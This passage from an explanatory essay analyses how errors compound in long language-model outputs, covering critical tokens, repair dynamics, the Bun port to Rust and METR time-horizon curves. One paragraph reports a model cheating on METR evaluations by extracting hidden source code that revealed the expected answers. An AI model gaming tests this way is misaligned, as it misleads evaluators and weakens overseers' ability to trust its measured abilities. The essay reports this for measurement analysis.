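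The 36.8% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of a language model's errors that are harmless. Some of the harmless changes only reordered statements whose order doesn't matter, which would not count as an error in a model's output. The changes were also random, while language models make errors that look plausible, such as writing `<` in place of `>`, and plausible errors may be harmful more often. Finding the fatal share for a particular model requires classifying a sample of that model's own errors by their consequences.

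### Tokens that decide the outcome

Another way to find the important steps is to measure how each token changes the chance of success. In the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a language model from Microsoft, a model completes the answer many times after a given token, and a program checks what share of the completions is correct. A token is pivotal if this share changes sharply when the model writes it. In one example, GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, started with a 31% chance of solving a mathematics problem, and the researchers sampled 529 completions after each token. The word "negative" made success likely, but an opening bracket followed by "a" soon put it at risk again. A handful of tokens changed the chance of success by 20 percentage points or more.

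Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one of the report's examples, two ways of rearranging an equation were equally valid, but the model reached the right answer more reliably with one of them. In the product formula, a token that leads to the less reliable way has an error rate of zero but raises the error rates of the tokens after it. A reviewer who checks each token for correctness will miss it. The report does not give the overall share of tokens that are pivotal. Its search covered only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare when a task is very easy or very hard.

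*Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) examined 200 wrong solutions to mathematics problems by a version of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers sampled 64 completions after every token in each solution. They looked for the first token after which none of the 64 completions was correct, and required that fewer than 5% be correct after any later token. Such a token, which they call a critical token, appeared in 199 of the 200 solutions. In one solution it was "owed", and replacing it with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely. When the researchers barred the critical token and let the model choose another, about 30% of single attempts succeeded.

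Almost every failure contains a critical token, which is not very surprising because any attempt that ends in a wrong answer must at some point have lost most of its chance of success. Human reviewers had marked the error in each solution, but the critical token was a different one in 65% of the solutions from the easier set of problems and 87% of those from the harder set. In the harder set, it came before the marked error in 56 cases and after it in 31. Fixing the marked error may therefore leave the cause of the failure in place. About 70% of attempts that avoided one critical token still failed in some other way.

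To estimate what share of all tokens can ruin the result, one has to look at successful solutions too. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions to school mathematics problems from five models. At every position, they replaced the token with the model's second choice and, separately, with its third choice, and let the model finish each version. If both versions led to a wrong answer, they counted the original token as critical. Between 6.7% and 11.6% of tokens were critical, depending on the model. Digits and other numbers made up over 80% of the critical tokens for one model and over half for another, so the share of critical tokens could be quite different for programs. The models' confidence did not help identify critical tokens. For one model, the average probability of the chosen token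 was 0.905 at critical positions and 0.904 elsewhere.

Disagreement between two models seems to be a better signal. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a model trained for reasoning replaced an ordinary model's tokens wherever the two disagreed strongly. Replacing about 4% of the tokens this way worked better than replacing a random 25% or the first 25%. With a different pair of models, closing most of the gap between them required replacing about 20% of the tokens, so the share that needs replacing varies.

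Direct evidence for programming is scarcer. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) examines functions that models write for existing software projects. In one example, a project deletes items in the order they arrived, but the model chose the wrong operation at one point and built the rest of the function around it. The tokens where such errors begin don't all belong to one grammatical category, so a simple rule can't pick them out in advance.

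### Correcting the exponent

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, use the idea of decisive tokens to argue that long outputs are much more reliable than (1 − ε)ⁿ suggests. They divide the n tokens into k key tokens and the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here e_key is the error rate at key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate at other tokens. The paper estimates that 5 to 10% of tokens are key and suggests that k grows more slowly than the length of the text, or even stops growing.

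The formula is sound, but its numbers are assumptions when it is applied to programs. The 9% figure is the share of tokens in natural text that one study found to depend noticeably on distant context. Other experiments found that changing a well-chosen 5 to 10% of the tokens can reverse a model's decision. Neither result measures the share of tokens at which an error would be fatal. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to predict from the nearby text, yet leaving it out can stop the program. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k, e_key and e_non together on one benchmark. Their suggestion about k is also doubtful for programs, where each new function brings new decisions. Among the solutions that Ruan and colleagues studied, those of 85 to 90 tokens had roughly 8 to 10 critical tokens and those of 220 to 240 tokens had roughly 16 to 22, although the longer solutions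 came from different models.

Suppose nevertheless that errors are fatal at exactly 5% of the tokens in a program of 10,000 tokens, and harmless at all others. The exponent is then 500 instead of 10,000. The effect on the success rate depends on where the model makes its errors. In all four rows below, the average error rate is 0.1% per token, or ten errors per program:

| Decisive tokens | Error rate at decisive tokens | Share of programs that work |
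|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.00005 |
| 500 | 0.1% | 0.61 |
| 500 | 1% | 0.007 |
| 500 | 2% | 0.00004 |

The correction raises the success rate from almost zero to 61% if errors are equally frequent at all tokens, but it makes no difference if all ten errors fall on decisive tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues expect errors to be more frequent at decisive tokens, so the second row is probably too optimistic. The correction also assumes that errors at other tokens are harmless. If each of the other 9,500 tokens had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a fatal error, that alone would limit the success rate to 39%.

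The error rate can also be calculated from the success rate. If a system completes half of all 10,000-token programs and its error rate is constant, it makes about 0.00007 unrepaired fatal errors per token, or one in roughly 14,000 tokens. If 500 of the tokens in each program are decisive, the error rate at each of those is about 0.14%. The system may write wrong tokens much more often than this, because these rates exclude errors that are harmless or that compilers and tests help it repair.

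### Errors in a program that is already broken

A second syntax error in a program makes no difference until somebody fixes the first, and then it stops the program from running. A crash can similarly hide a later mistake, because the computer never reaches it.

Two errors can also cancel each other out. If the order function subtracts every price and then returns the total with its sign reversed, the answer is right, and correcting just one of the two lines makes it wrong. Schulte and colleagues saw a similar effect when random changes repaired their planted bugs. Only 12% of these repairs were within five lines of the bug. The others changed a different part of the program so that the bug no longer had any effect.

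Someone who estimates a fatal error rate should count only the first fatal error in each program. Suppose a reviewer examines 100 programs of 1,000 tokens each, of which 60 work and 40 contain three fatal errors each. Dividing all 120 errors by 100,000 tokens gives a rate of 0.12%, from which the product formula predicts that 30% of programs work. But 60% actually work, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.05% per token.

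### Partial credit

Many clients will pay something for a program that does most of what they wanted. Suppose the 1,000-token program consists of ten separate functions of 100 tokens each, and the client pays 100 euros for each function that works. An error now ruins one function instead of the whole program. In a less favourable arrangement, 100 of the tokens form shared code that the other nine functions all need, and the client pays a ninth of the 1,000 euros for each of the nine. The expected worth in euros is:

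| Fatal error rate per token | All or nothing | Nine functions and shared code | Ten separate functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 134 | 366 |
| 0.1% | 368 | 819 | 905 |
| 0.01% | 905 | 980 | 990 |

Partial credit makes the most difference for unreliable systems. At an error rate of 1%, the program with ten separate functions is worth thousands of times as much as the one that must be entirely correct. At 0.01%, it is worth less than 10% more. If the client paid for each correct token, the value would fall linearly as the error rate rose, as it did for the photographs.

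Kremer's formula also covers errors that only reduce the value, which have a similar effect. If each error removes 5% of the remaining value, a model with an error rate of 1% per token produces an expected 606 euros.

These calculations assume that an error affects only the part that contains it and that the client can tell which parts work. In Python, a syntax error in one of the ten functions prevents all of them from running if they are in the same file. If one function instead gives wrong answers without an error message, the client can still use the other nine, provided they know which one is wrong. If they know only that one of the ten is wrong, they may not be able to trust any of them.

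## Checking whether errors cluster, multiply or get repaired

Some researchers have read the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ as proof that language models must fail at long tasks. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented it at a debate at New York University, on a slide saying that autoregressive language models, which write token by token, are doomed. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) pictures all possible token sequences as a tree and the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He thinks training can reduce e, but only a major redesign can solve the problem. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025.

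The argument assumes that e is the same at every token, that errors at different tokens are independent, and that an answer never returns to the tree once it has left. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether the process might correct itself. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether the assumptions hold for trained models when a verifier checks their work.

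Independence matters least of the three assumptions. The formula does not need it if e is the probability that an answer still inside the smaller tree leaves it at the next token, because e is then a conditional error rate, like ε. The assumption that an answer never returns to the tree is true by definition if the tree contains every text that can still end in a correct answer. But e is then much smaller than the rate of wrong tokens, because an answer stays inside the tree when the model writes a wrong line and then corrects it.

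The argument also depends on e staying above some minimum as the text grows. Suppose the chance of a fatal error were 1% at the first token, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth of that first chance at the third, and so on. These chances add up to less than 1.7% however long the text is, so more than 98% of answers would be correct at any length. In programming, the chance of a fatal error doesn't fall this fast, because each new function can go wrong in new ways. Still, the exponential decline depends on an assumption about e that only measurements can support.

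A related argument is that each token takes the text further from anything the model saw in training. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* replies that unfamiliar text need not be incoherent or false.

### When errors fall in the same runs

Independence matters more to someone who knows only an average error rate. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls per run, and each call is wrong in 1% of all runs. The share of runs without any error then depends on how the errors fall:

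| How the errors fall | Runs without an error |
|---|---|
| exactly one in every run | 0% |
| independently | 37% |
| half the runs have an error rate of 2% per call, the other half 0% | 57% |
| after each error, the next call is also wrong half the time | 60% |
| a tenth of the runs have an error rate of 9.1% per call, the others 0.1% | 81% |
| all in the same 1% of runs | 99% |

For a fixed total number of errors, clustering them in some runs raises the success rate because it leaves more runs with no errors. Errors may cluster this way because some tasks are harder than others. The curve (1 − ε)ⁿ bends upwards, so its average over easy and hard runs is higher than its value at the average error rate. Concentrating the errors at particular steps of every run lowers the success rate, as in the example of the program with ten very unreliable tokens.

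Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) make the opposite claim in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*. They trained small models on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi and used (1 − ε)ⁿ to explain the results. They call the formula an upper bound on success because positive correlations, in which an error makes the next step harder, "can only reduce the actual success rate".

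This is wrong for runs that must be free of errors, under either meaning of ε. If ε is an average over all steps, positive correlation between two steps raises the chance that both are right, as in the earlier two-step task whose errors always occurred in the same runs. If ε is the error rate given no earlier error, it doesn't matter how an error affects later steps, because the run has already failed.

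The claim can be right for tasks that can continue after an error. Mannem and colleagues end a run at the first illegal move, but a legal move in the wrong direction only delays the model, which may use up to twice the minimum number of moves. If such a detour makes the next move harder, it lowers the chance of reaching the goal. They are also right that a constant ε is too optimistic if the error rate rises as a run gets longer, including in runs that have gone well so far.

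Their results also show why a success rate that falls as tasks get longer is weak evidence of accumulating errors. Their best model on the Towers of Hanoi solved a puzzle with one disk but none with two or more, which they attribute to compounding errors. But two disks need only three moves, and 86% of attempts would succeed at the 5% error rate per move in their worked example. The model must have had a much higher error rate on some moves, so the small number of extra moves can't explain the failure.

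A log of complete runs is enough to check whether errors cluster. If an agent averages one error per 100 calls and its errors are independent, at most about 37% of its 100-call runs will be flawless. If 60% are flawless, the errors cluster. This could happen because some tasks are harder than others or because one error causes more, and these explanations can't be distinguished from the log alone. Separating them requires planting errors and observing what the model does next.

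### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues did this with their running-sum task, in which a list pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In the basic version, the model receives one word per turn and replies with the new total. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge, so it can fail only by carrying out the instructions badly.

The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models answered without writing down any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half its runs. The error rate on individual turns rose as the runs went on.

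The decline might have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which they attribute to length. Accuracy fell further as they increased the share of errors. This second effect is self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to err more often when its own earlier errors are in its context.

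Larger models were better at handling long histories but not planted errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but their accuracy dropped as the share of wrong answers in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

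The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely one. The setup also removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the text, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Just asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not stop planted errors from lowering its accuracy.

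Other remedies had mixed results. When the researchers told Gemma3 models to check the previous total at every turn, accuracy rose at first but collapsed once the checks had used up the space for text. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped considerably. This works for a running sum, where the model needs only the last total, but a programmer may need to recall a decision made hundreds of steps earlier. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

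The researchers also gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the largest number they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed to handle more than six. The table gives the results for thinking models, with the constant error rate that would produce the same success rate if nobody repaired any errors:

| Model | Words added in one turn | Equivalent error rate per addition |
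|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The actual rate of slips may have been higher, because a model can correct itself while it thinks. Each step here is one addition, so these rates don't apply to tokens in a program. All four models date from 2025, and Sinha and colleagues say their results describe the models of the time, not a permanent limit of the technology.

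A running sum is a very artificial task, and a model could in principle learn to add many numbers at once instead of one after another. The researchers therefore repeated the single-turn test with multiplying chains of small matrices, which is harder to do all at once. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices, while thinking models could multiply much longer chains.

For more realistic evidence, the researchers read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. In one of these failures, an agent endlessly reworded its search and paged through irrelevant results. The percentages depend on the researchers' judgement, and they acknowledge that it is often debatable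 whether a step in such tasks was correct.

If every error in a program is fatal, self-conditioning does not lower the success rate, since it begins only after the first error. But it can greatly distort an estimate of the success rate based on the average error rate. Suppose a model writes 1,000-token programs with an error rate of 0.1% per token until its first error and 1% per token afterwards. It averages about 4.3 errors per program, or 0.43% per token. With this average, the product formula gives a success rate of 1.3%. The actual rate is 37%, because the chance of writing a program without errors depends only on the 0.1% rate.

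An appendix of *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gives a formula for errors that make later errors more likely. If every earlier failure adds a fixed amount to the chance of later ones, the failure rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate without earlier errors and c is the strength of the effect. With q = 0.1% and c = 0.5%, the rate reaches about 1.2% at step 500. The paper does not fit c to any data, and the effects of real errors may not add up this way.

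### What two proofs assume

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a version of LeCun's result without assuming independence or a constant error rate. An output is acceptable if its distance from a correct one, which for a program could be the number of failed tests, is within some tolerance. Suppose that as long as the text is still acceptable, each new token has at least a probability ε of adding an error that alone exceeds the whole tolerance. Then a text of L tokens is acceptable with probability at most e^(−εL). For 1,000 tokens and an ε of 0.1%, this limit is 37%.

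The proof requires that later tokens never undo an error, that the distances caused by separate errors add up, and that ε never falls below its minimum. A model that goes back and corrects its code violates the first condition. Majumdar also considers a verifier that inspects the text from time to time and replaces wrong parts, so an error affects later tokens only until the next inspection.

He expects this to work well for code, where tokens depend mostly on nearby ones, and badly for poetry, where a word choice may depend on the whole poem. The evidence for code comes from measurements on 32-token stretches from sets of small programming problems. A stretch that short can contain a pair of brackets, but not two files that have to write dates in the same order. In large programs, errors that break agreement between such distant parts may be much harder to catch.

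The main theorem in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gives a guaranteed minimum instead of a limit. A system divides a task into N steps and checks the result of each. If the check rejects a result, the system tries again from the last accepted one, up to R times, and gives up if every attempt fails. Let ρ be the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α the highest chance that an accepted result is wrong, both measured when all earlier results are correct. The probability that the whole task succeeds is then at least

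[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

In the paper's example, a task has 100 steps with up to 12 attempts each. The check rejects half of all attempts, and 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. The formula guarantees a success rate above 95%, and the system needs fewer than 200 attempts on average.

The steps may depend on one another in any way, since the limits ρ and α hold after every correct history. But repeated attempts at the same step must be independent, with the same probabilities each time. A programming agent that reads the compiler's error message before trying again doesn't meet this condition, although the message probably helps the agent.

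Extra attempts reduce the risk of giving up, but they don't stop wrong results from passing the check. For a task of 1,000 steps, a guaranteed success rate of 95% requires that fewer than one in about 19,500 accepted results be wrong, even with unlimited attempts. The requirement is so strict because the theorem allows for the worst case, in which the system never repairs a wrong result it has accepted.

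### When the system repairs its own errors

Suppose instead that the work is always in one of two states, correct or broken. A step breaks correct work with probability ε, and a step repairs broken work with probability r. If cₜ is the probability that the work is correct after t steps, then

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ(1 − ε) + (1 − cₜ)r.

The first term covers correct work that stays correct, and the second covers broken work that the system repairs. The probability settles at the value c where breakages and repairs balance, cε = (1 − c)r, which gives

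c = r / (r + ε).

With an error rate of 1% and a repair rate of 10% per step, this is 0.10/0.11, or 91%. The work stays correct for 100 steps on average and then stays broken for 10, so it is correct during 100 of every 110 steps. If the work starts out correct, the exact probability after t steps is

cₜ = r/(r + ε) + ε/(r + ε) × (1 − ε − r)ᵗ.

With these numbers, the last term shrinks by 11% at every step and is negligible after about 50 steps, so the length of the task no longer matters beyond that point. Almost every long run contains errors, but at any given moment the system has repaired most of them.

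Some errors are beyond repair, for instance because nobody notices them. Suppose that 1% of all errors are of this kind, so that each step has a 0.01% chance of ruining the work permanently. After 1,000 steps, the work has escaped permanent damage with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90%, and it is correct in 91% of those cases, which gives 82% overall. For other lengths, the chance that the work is correct at the end is:

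| Steps | No repair | All errors repairable | 1% of errors beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% | 82% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 91% | 33% |
| 100,000 | practically 0% | 91% | 0.004% |

If a system can repair 99% of its errors, the exponential decline returns, but a hundred times more slowly. Its chance of success falls about as much over 100,000 steps as it would over 1,000 steps without repair. LeCun's formula still describes the decline if e is the rate of errors that can't be repaired, which may be far below the rate of wrong tokens. If the 1,000-token program follows this model, its expected value at an error rate of 1% per token rises from 4 cents to about 820 euros.

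The 91% applies to a system that stops at an arbitrary moment. If it spends another 20 steps only on finding and fixing mistakes, without adding new ones, the figure rises to about 99%, not counting errors that can't be repaired. This is a reason to plan time for checking after the program is written.

Errors that last a long time do harm out of proportion to their frequency. Suppose 0.9% of steps introduce an error, such as a missing bracket, that the system repairs after two steps on average, and 0.1% introduce one that lasts 100 steps. If we add up the number of steps each error lasts, the second kind accounts for about 85% of the total, even though it is one-ninth as common.

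The repair rate r is also unlikely to be constant. Self-conditioning works against repair, because an error that stays in the context makes further errors more likely. If r fell from 10% to 1%, the work would be correct only half the time. A model trained only on correct examples may have little practice recovering from mistakes. An operator can estimate r by planting known errors in half-finished work and counting the steps until the system fixes them. If the planted errors resemble the system's own, the fraction left at the end roughly estimates the share of errors the system can't repair.

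### A port of half a million lines

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large project that depended on repair. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, has more than 22 million monthly downloads. Jarred Sumner originally wrote it in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to do much of the translation into another language, Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments.

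The change from Zig to Rust was meant to make errors easier to catch. Many of Bun's bugs involved using memory that the program had already released. Such a bug may go unnoticed in Zig until the program crashes, but in the safe part of Rust the compiler rejects the code before it can run, so a larger share of these errors gets repaired.

Sumner began with written rules for the translation and a trial on three files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude in parallel on all 1,448 files. The copies soon interfered with each other's work, for example when one discarded changes that others had not yet saved. Sumner changed their instructions to prevent the same mistake from recurring, instead of fixing the damage by hand.

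Two other copies of Claude reviewed every piece of code, with instructions to assume that it was wrong. They saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, which kept the author's earlier mistakes in reasoning out of their context.

The translation was complete after about two days, but nothing worked. The copies had not been allowed to run the compiler while they wrote. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, they then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours. Next they worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain a million assertions (statements that a result must have a particular value). The tests are written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests could check the Rust version. The whole project took 11 days.

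The compiler reported about one error for every 335 lines of the original. This is a crude measure, because one mistake can cause several messages and some errors appear only after others are fixed. Even so, the project would have had no chance without repair. To have even a 50% chance of writing 535,496 lines without an error, a system would need an error rate of about one in 770,000 lines. The model's error rate was far higher, but it didn't need to be that low because the compiler found these errors and reported their locations.

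The compiler missed some errors. In one case, the new code passed memory to a library that would release it later, but Rust released it immediately. The library would have used the memory after that and then released it again. The code looked plausible, but a reviewing copy of Claude found the mistake before the code became part of the program. In July 2026, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and concluded that the new version of Bun was running on millions of devices.

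LeCun could reply that a model surrounded by compilers, tests and reviewers is the kind of redesign he asked for. His formula described a model that writes an answer from beginning to end, and such a model would have failed here. But his 2024 slides list tool use among the things these models are not good for, and the port relied on tools throughout.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not independent. He also monitored the work for most of the 11 days, read the output for problems and changed the procedure when he found any. Errors were unusually easy to find and repair in this task because the old program showed what the new one had to do, and the tests already existed. Someone who orders a new program usually has neither, so more of its errors will go unrepaired because nobody detects them. The reviewers were copies of the model that wrote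 the code, so they may also have missed the same things it missed. If every check had missed one fatal error per 100,000 lines, the new version of Bun would contain about five.

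## Measuring reliability on long tasks

Some fatal errors escape every check, so a log of detected errors isn't enough to determine how reliable a system is. A more direct method is to give the system whole tasks of different lengths and plot its success rate against task length. A client can use this curve to estimate the success rate for a task of a given length, and researchers have tried to infer from its shape how the errors arise.

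Tokens are a poor measure of a task's length, because two systems may write programs of very different sizes for the same task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures length by the time a skilled person needs to complete the task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR currently hires professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, a task with successful attempts of one hour and four hours would count as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable times, METR mostly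 relies on expert estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that these make up 29% of 228 tasks.

The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a log-logistic curve to the results:

success rate at length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) corresponds to a b of about 0.87, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 65% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 80%.

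A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human professionals two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. METR's professionals had never seen the project before, so their times are closer to those of a new hire, and a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work. Each task also has to be a coherent piece of work. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

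### Horizons up to November 2026

GPT-4, released in 2023, has an estimated horizon of 4 minutes, and METR estimates about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. When METR (2026) replaced its task collection with a larger one, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a faster doubling time of four months.

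On 8 May 2026 METR added Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, probably because too few of them are long. According to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, one version of the collection had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. If a model completes most of those, there is little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%.

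Cheating also makes reliability hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts, so a single figure for this model would reflect the scoring rules as much as the model itself.

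METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's employees judged none of the designs useful. A program could check the answers to all the older tasks, and training by reward works best on tasks of that kind. Horizons measured on the older tasks therefore probably overstate what agents can do when success is a matter of judgement.

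Companies' own records support the same conclusion. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's figures for real research tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks an AI can handle. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, so its figures are not a controlled measurement either.

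### From 50% to 99%

Succeeding on half of all attempts is a low standard for most paid work. METR also reports 80% horizons, but it doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could then distort the result. Anyone who wants a 99% horizon has to extrapolate, and the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

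Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest shape. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. If it is constant, success falls exponentially with length:

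success rate at length t = 0.5^(t/h)

If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time, its chance of completing a task is the product of its chances of getting through each minute. An agent with a 12-hour horizon, meaning a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human 12 hours, has about a 0.1% chance of failing in each minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

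Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the log-logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard curve in survival analysis that allows the hazard to change:

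success rate at length t = 0.5^((t/h)ᵏ)

The hazard is constant when k = 1, rises as the task goes on when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord (2026) gave up his earlier hypothesis because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He puts the typical value at about 0.6 for models and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is about 40% of the hazard after one hour.

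Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which is within the range that METR's tasks can measure. The three curves then give these horizons at higher success rates:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, b = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 31 min | 57 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 37 s | 3.6 min |

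All three curves give a 50% success rate at 12 hours, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of up to 17. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is 12 hours × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5. The Weibull curve raises the ratio of the logarithms to the power 1/0.6, and because that ratio is far below 1, the resulting horizon is much shorter.

Ord reports an even larger gap between the two curves that allow the hazard to change. In the fits he cites, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one, compared with about a sixth under the average slope used in the table. The log-logistic curve fits slightly better overall, but Ord considers the Weibull curve slightly more plausible before taking the fit into account. He concludes that nobody knows which is right and that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

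The order of the curves changes for tasks longer than the horizon. On a 48-hour task, the agent would succeed 6% of the time under a constant hazard, 20% under the Weibull curve and 23% under the log-logistic curve. A falling hazard is therefore better than a constant one for someone who can tolerate many failures on very long tasks, but worse for someone who needs short tasks done reliably.

Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how the difficulty of a task for AI depends on the time it takes a human, and found that difficulty barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Most of the 99% horizons in question fall in or near this range. A tiny change in the measured success rate can therefore move a 99% horizon from 3 minutes to 20. A client who needs 99% reliability should test the agent on many short tasks of the kind it will do, instead of calculating the 99% horizon from the 50%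 horizon.

Progress over time may be easier to predict. Ord notes that the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's 2025 data doubled every 212 and 213 days, respectively. He explains that horizons at all success rates grow by the same factor if better models reduce the hazard by that factor at every task length. If this trend continues, at seven months per doubling, the 99% horizon will reach 12 hours after about six doublings (three and a half years) under a constant hazard, or about ten doublings (about six years) under the Weibull curve.

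### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

METR uses different tasks at each length, and some are harder than others that take humans the same time. This variation in difficulty alone can make the hazard appear to fall as tasks get longer.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The hazard is constant in both groups, but the agent has a 16-hour half-life on easy tasks and a one-hour half-life on hard ones:

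| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent chance of failure per hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 12% |
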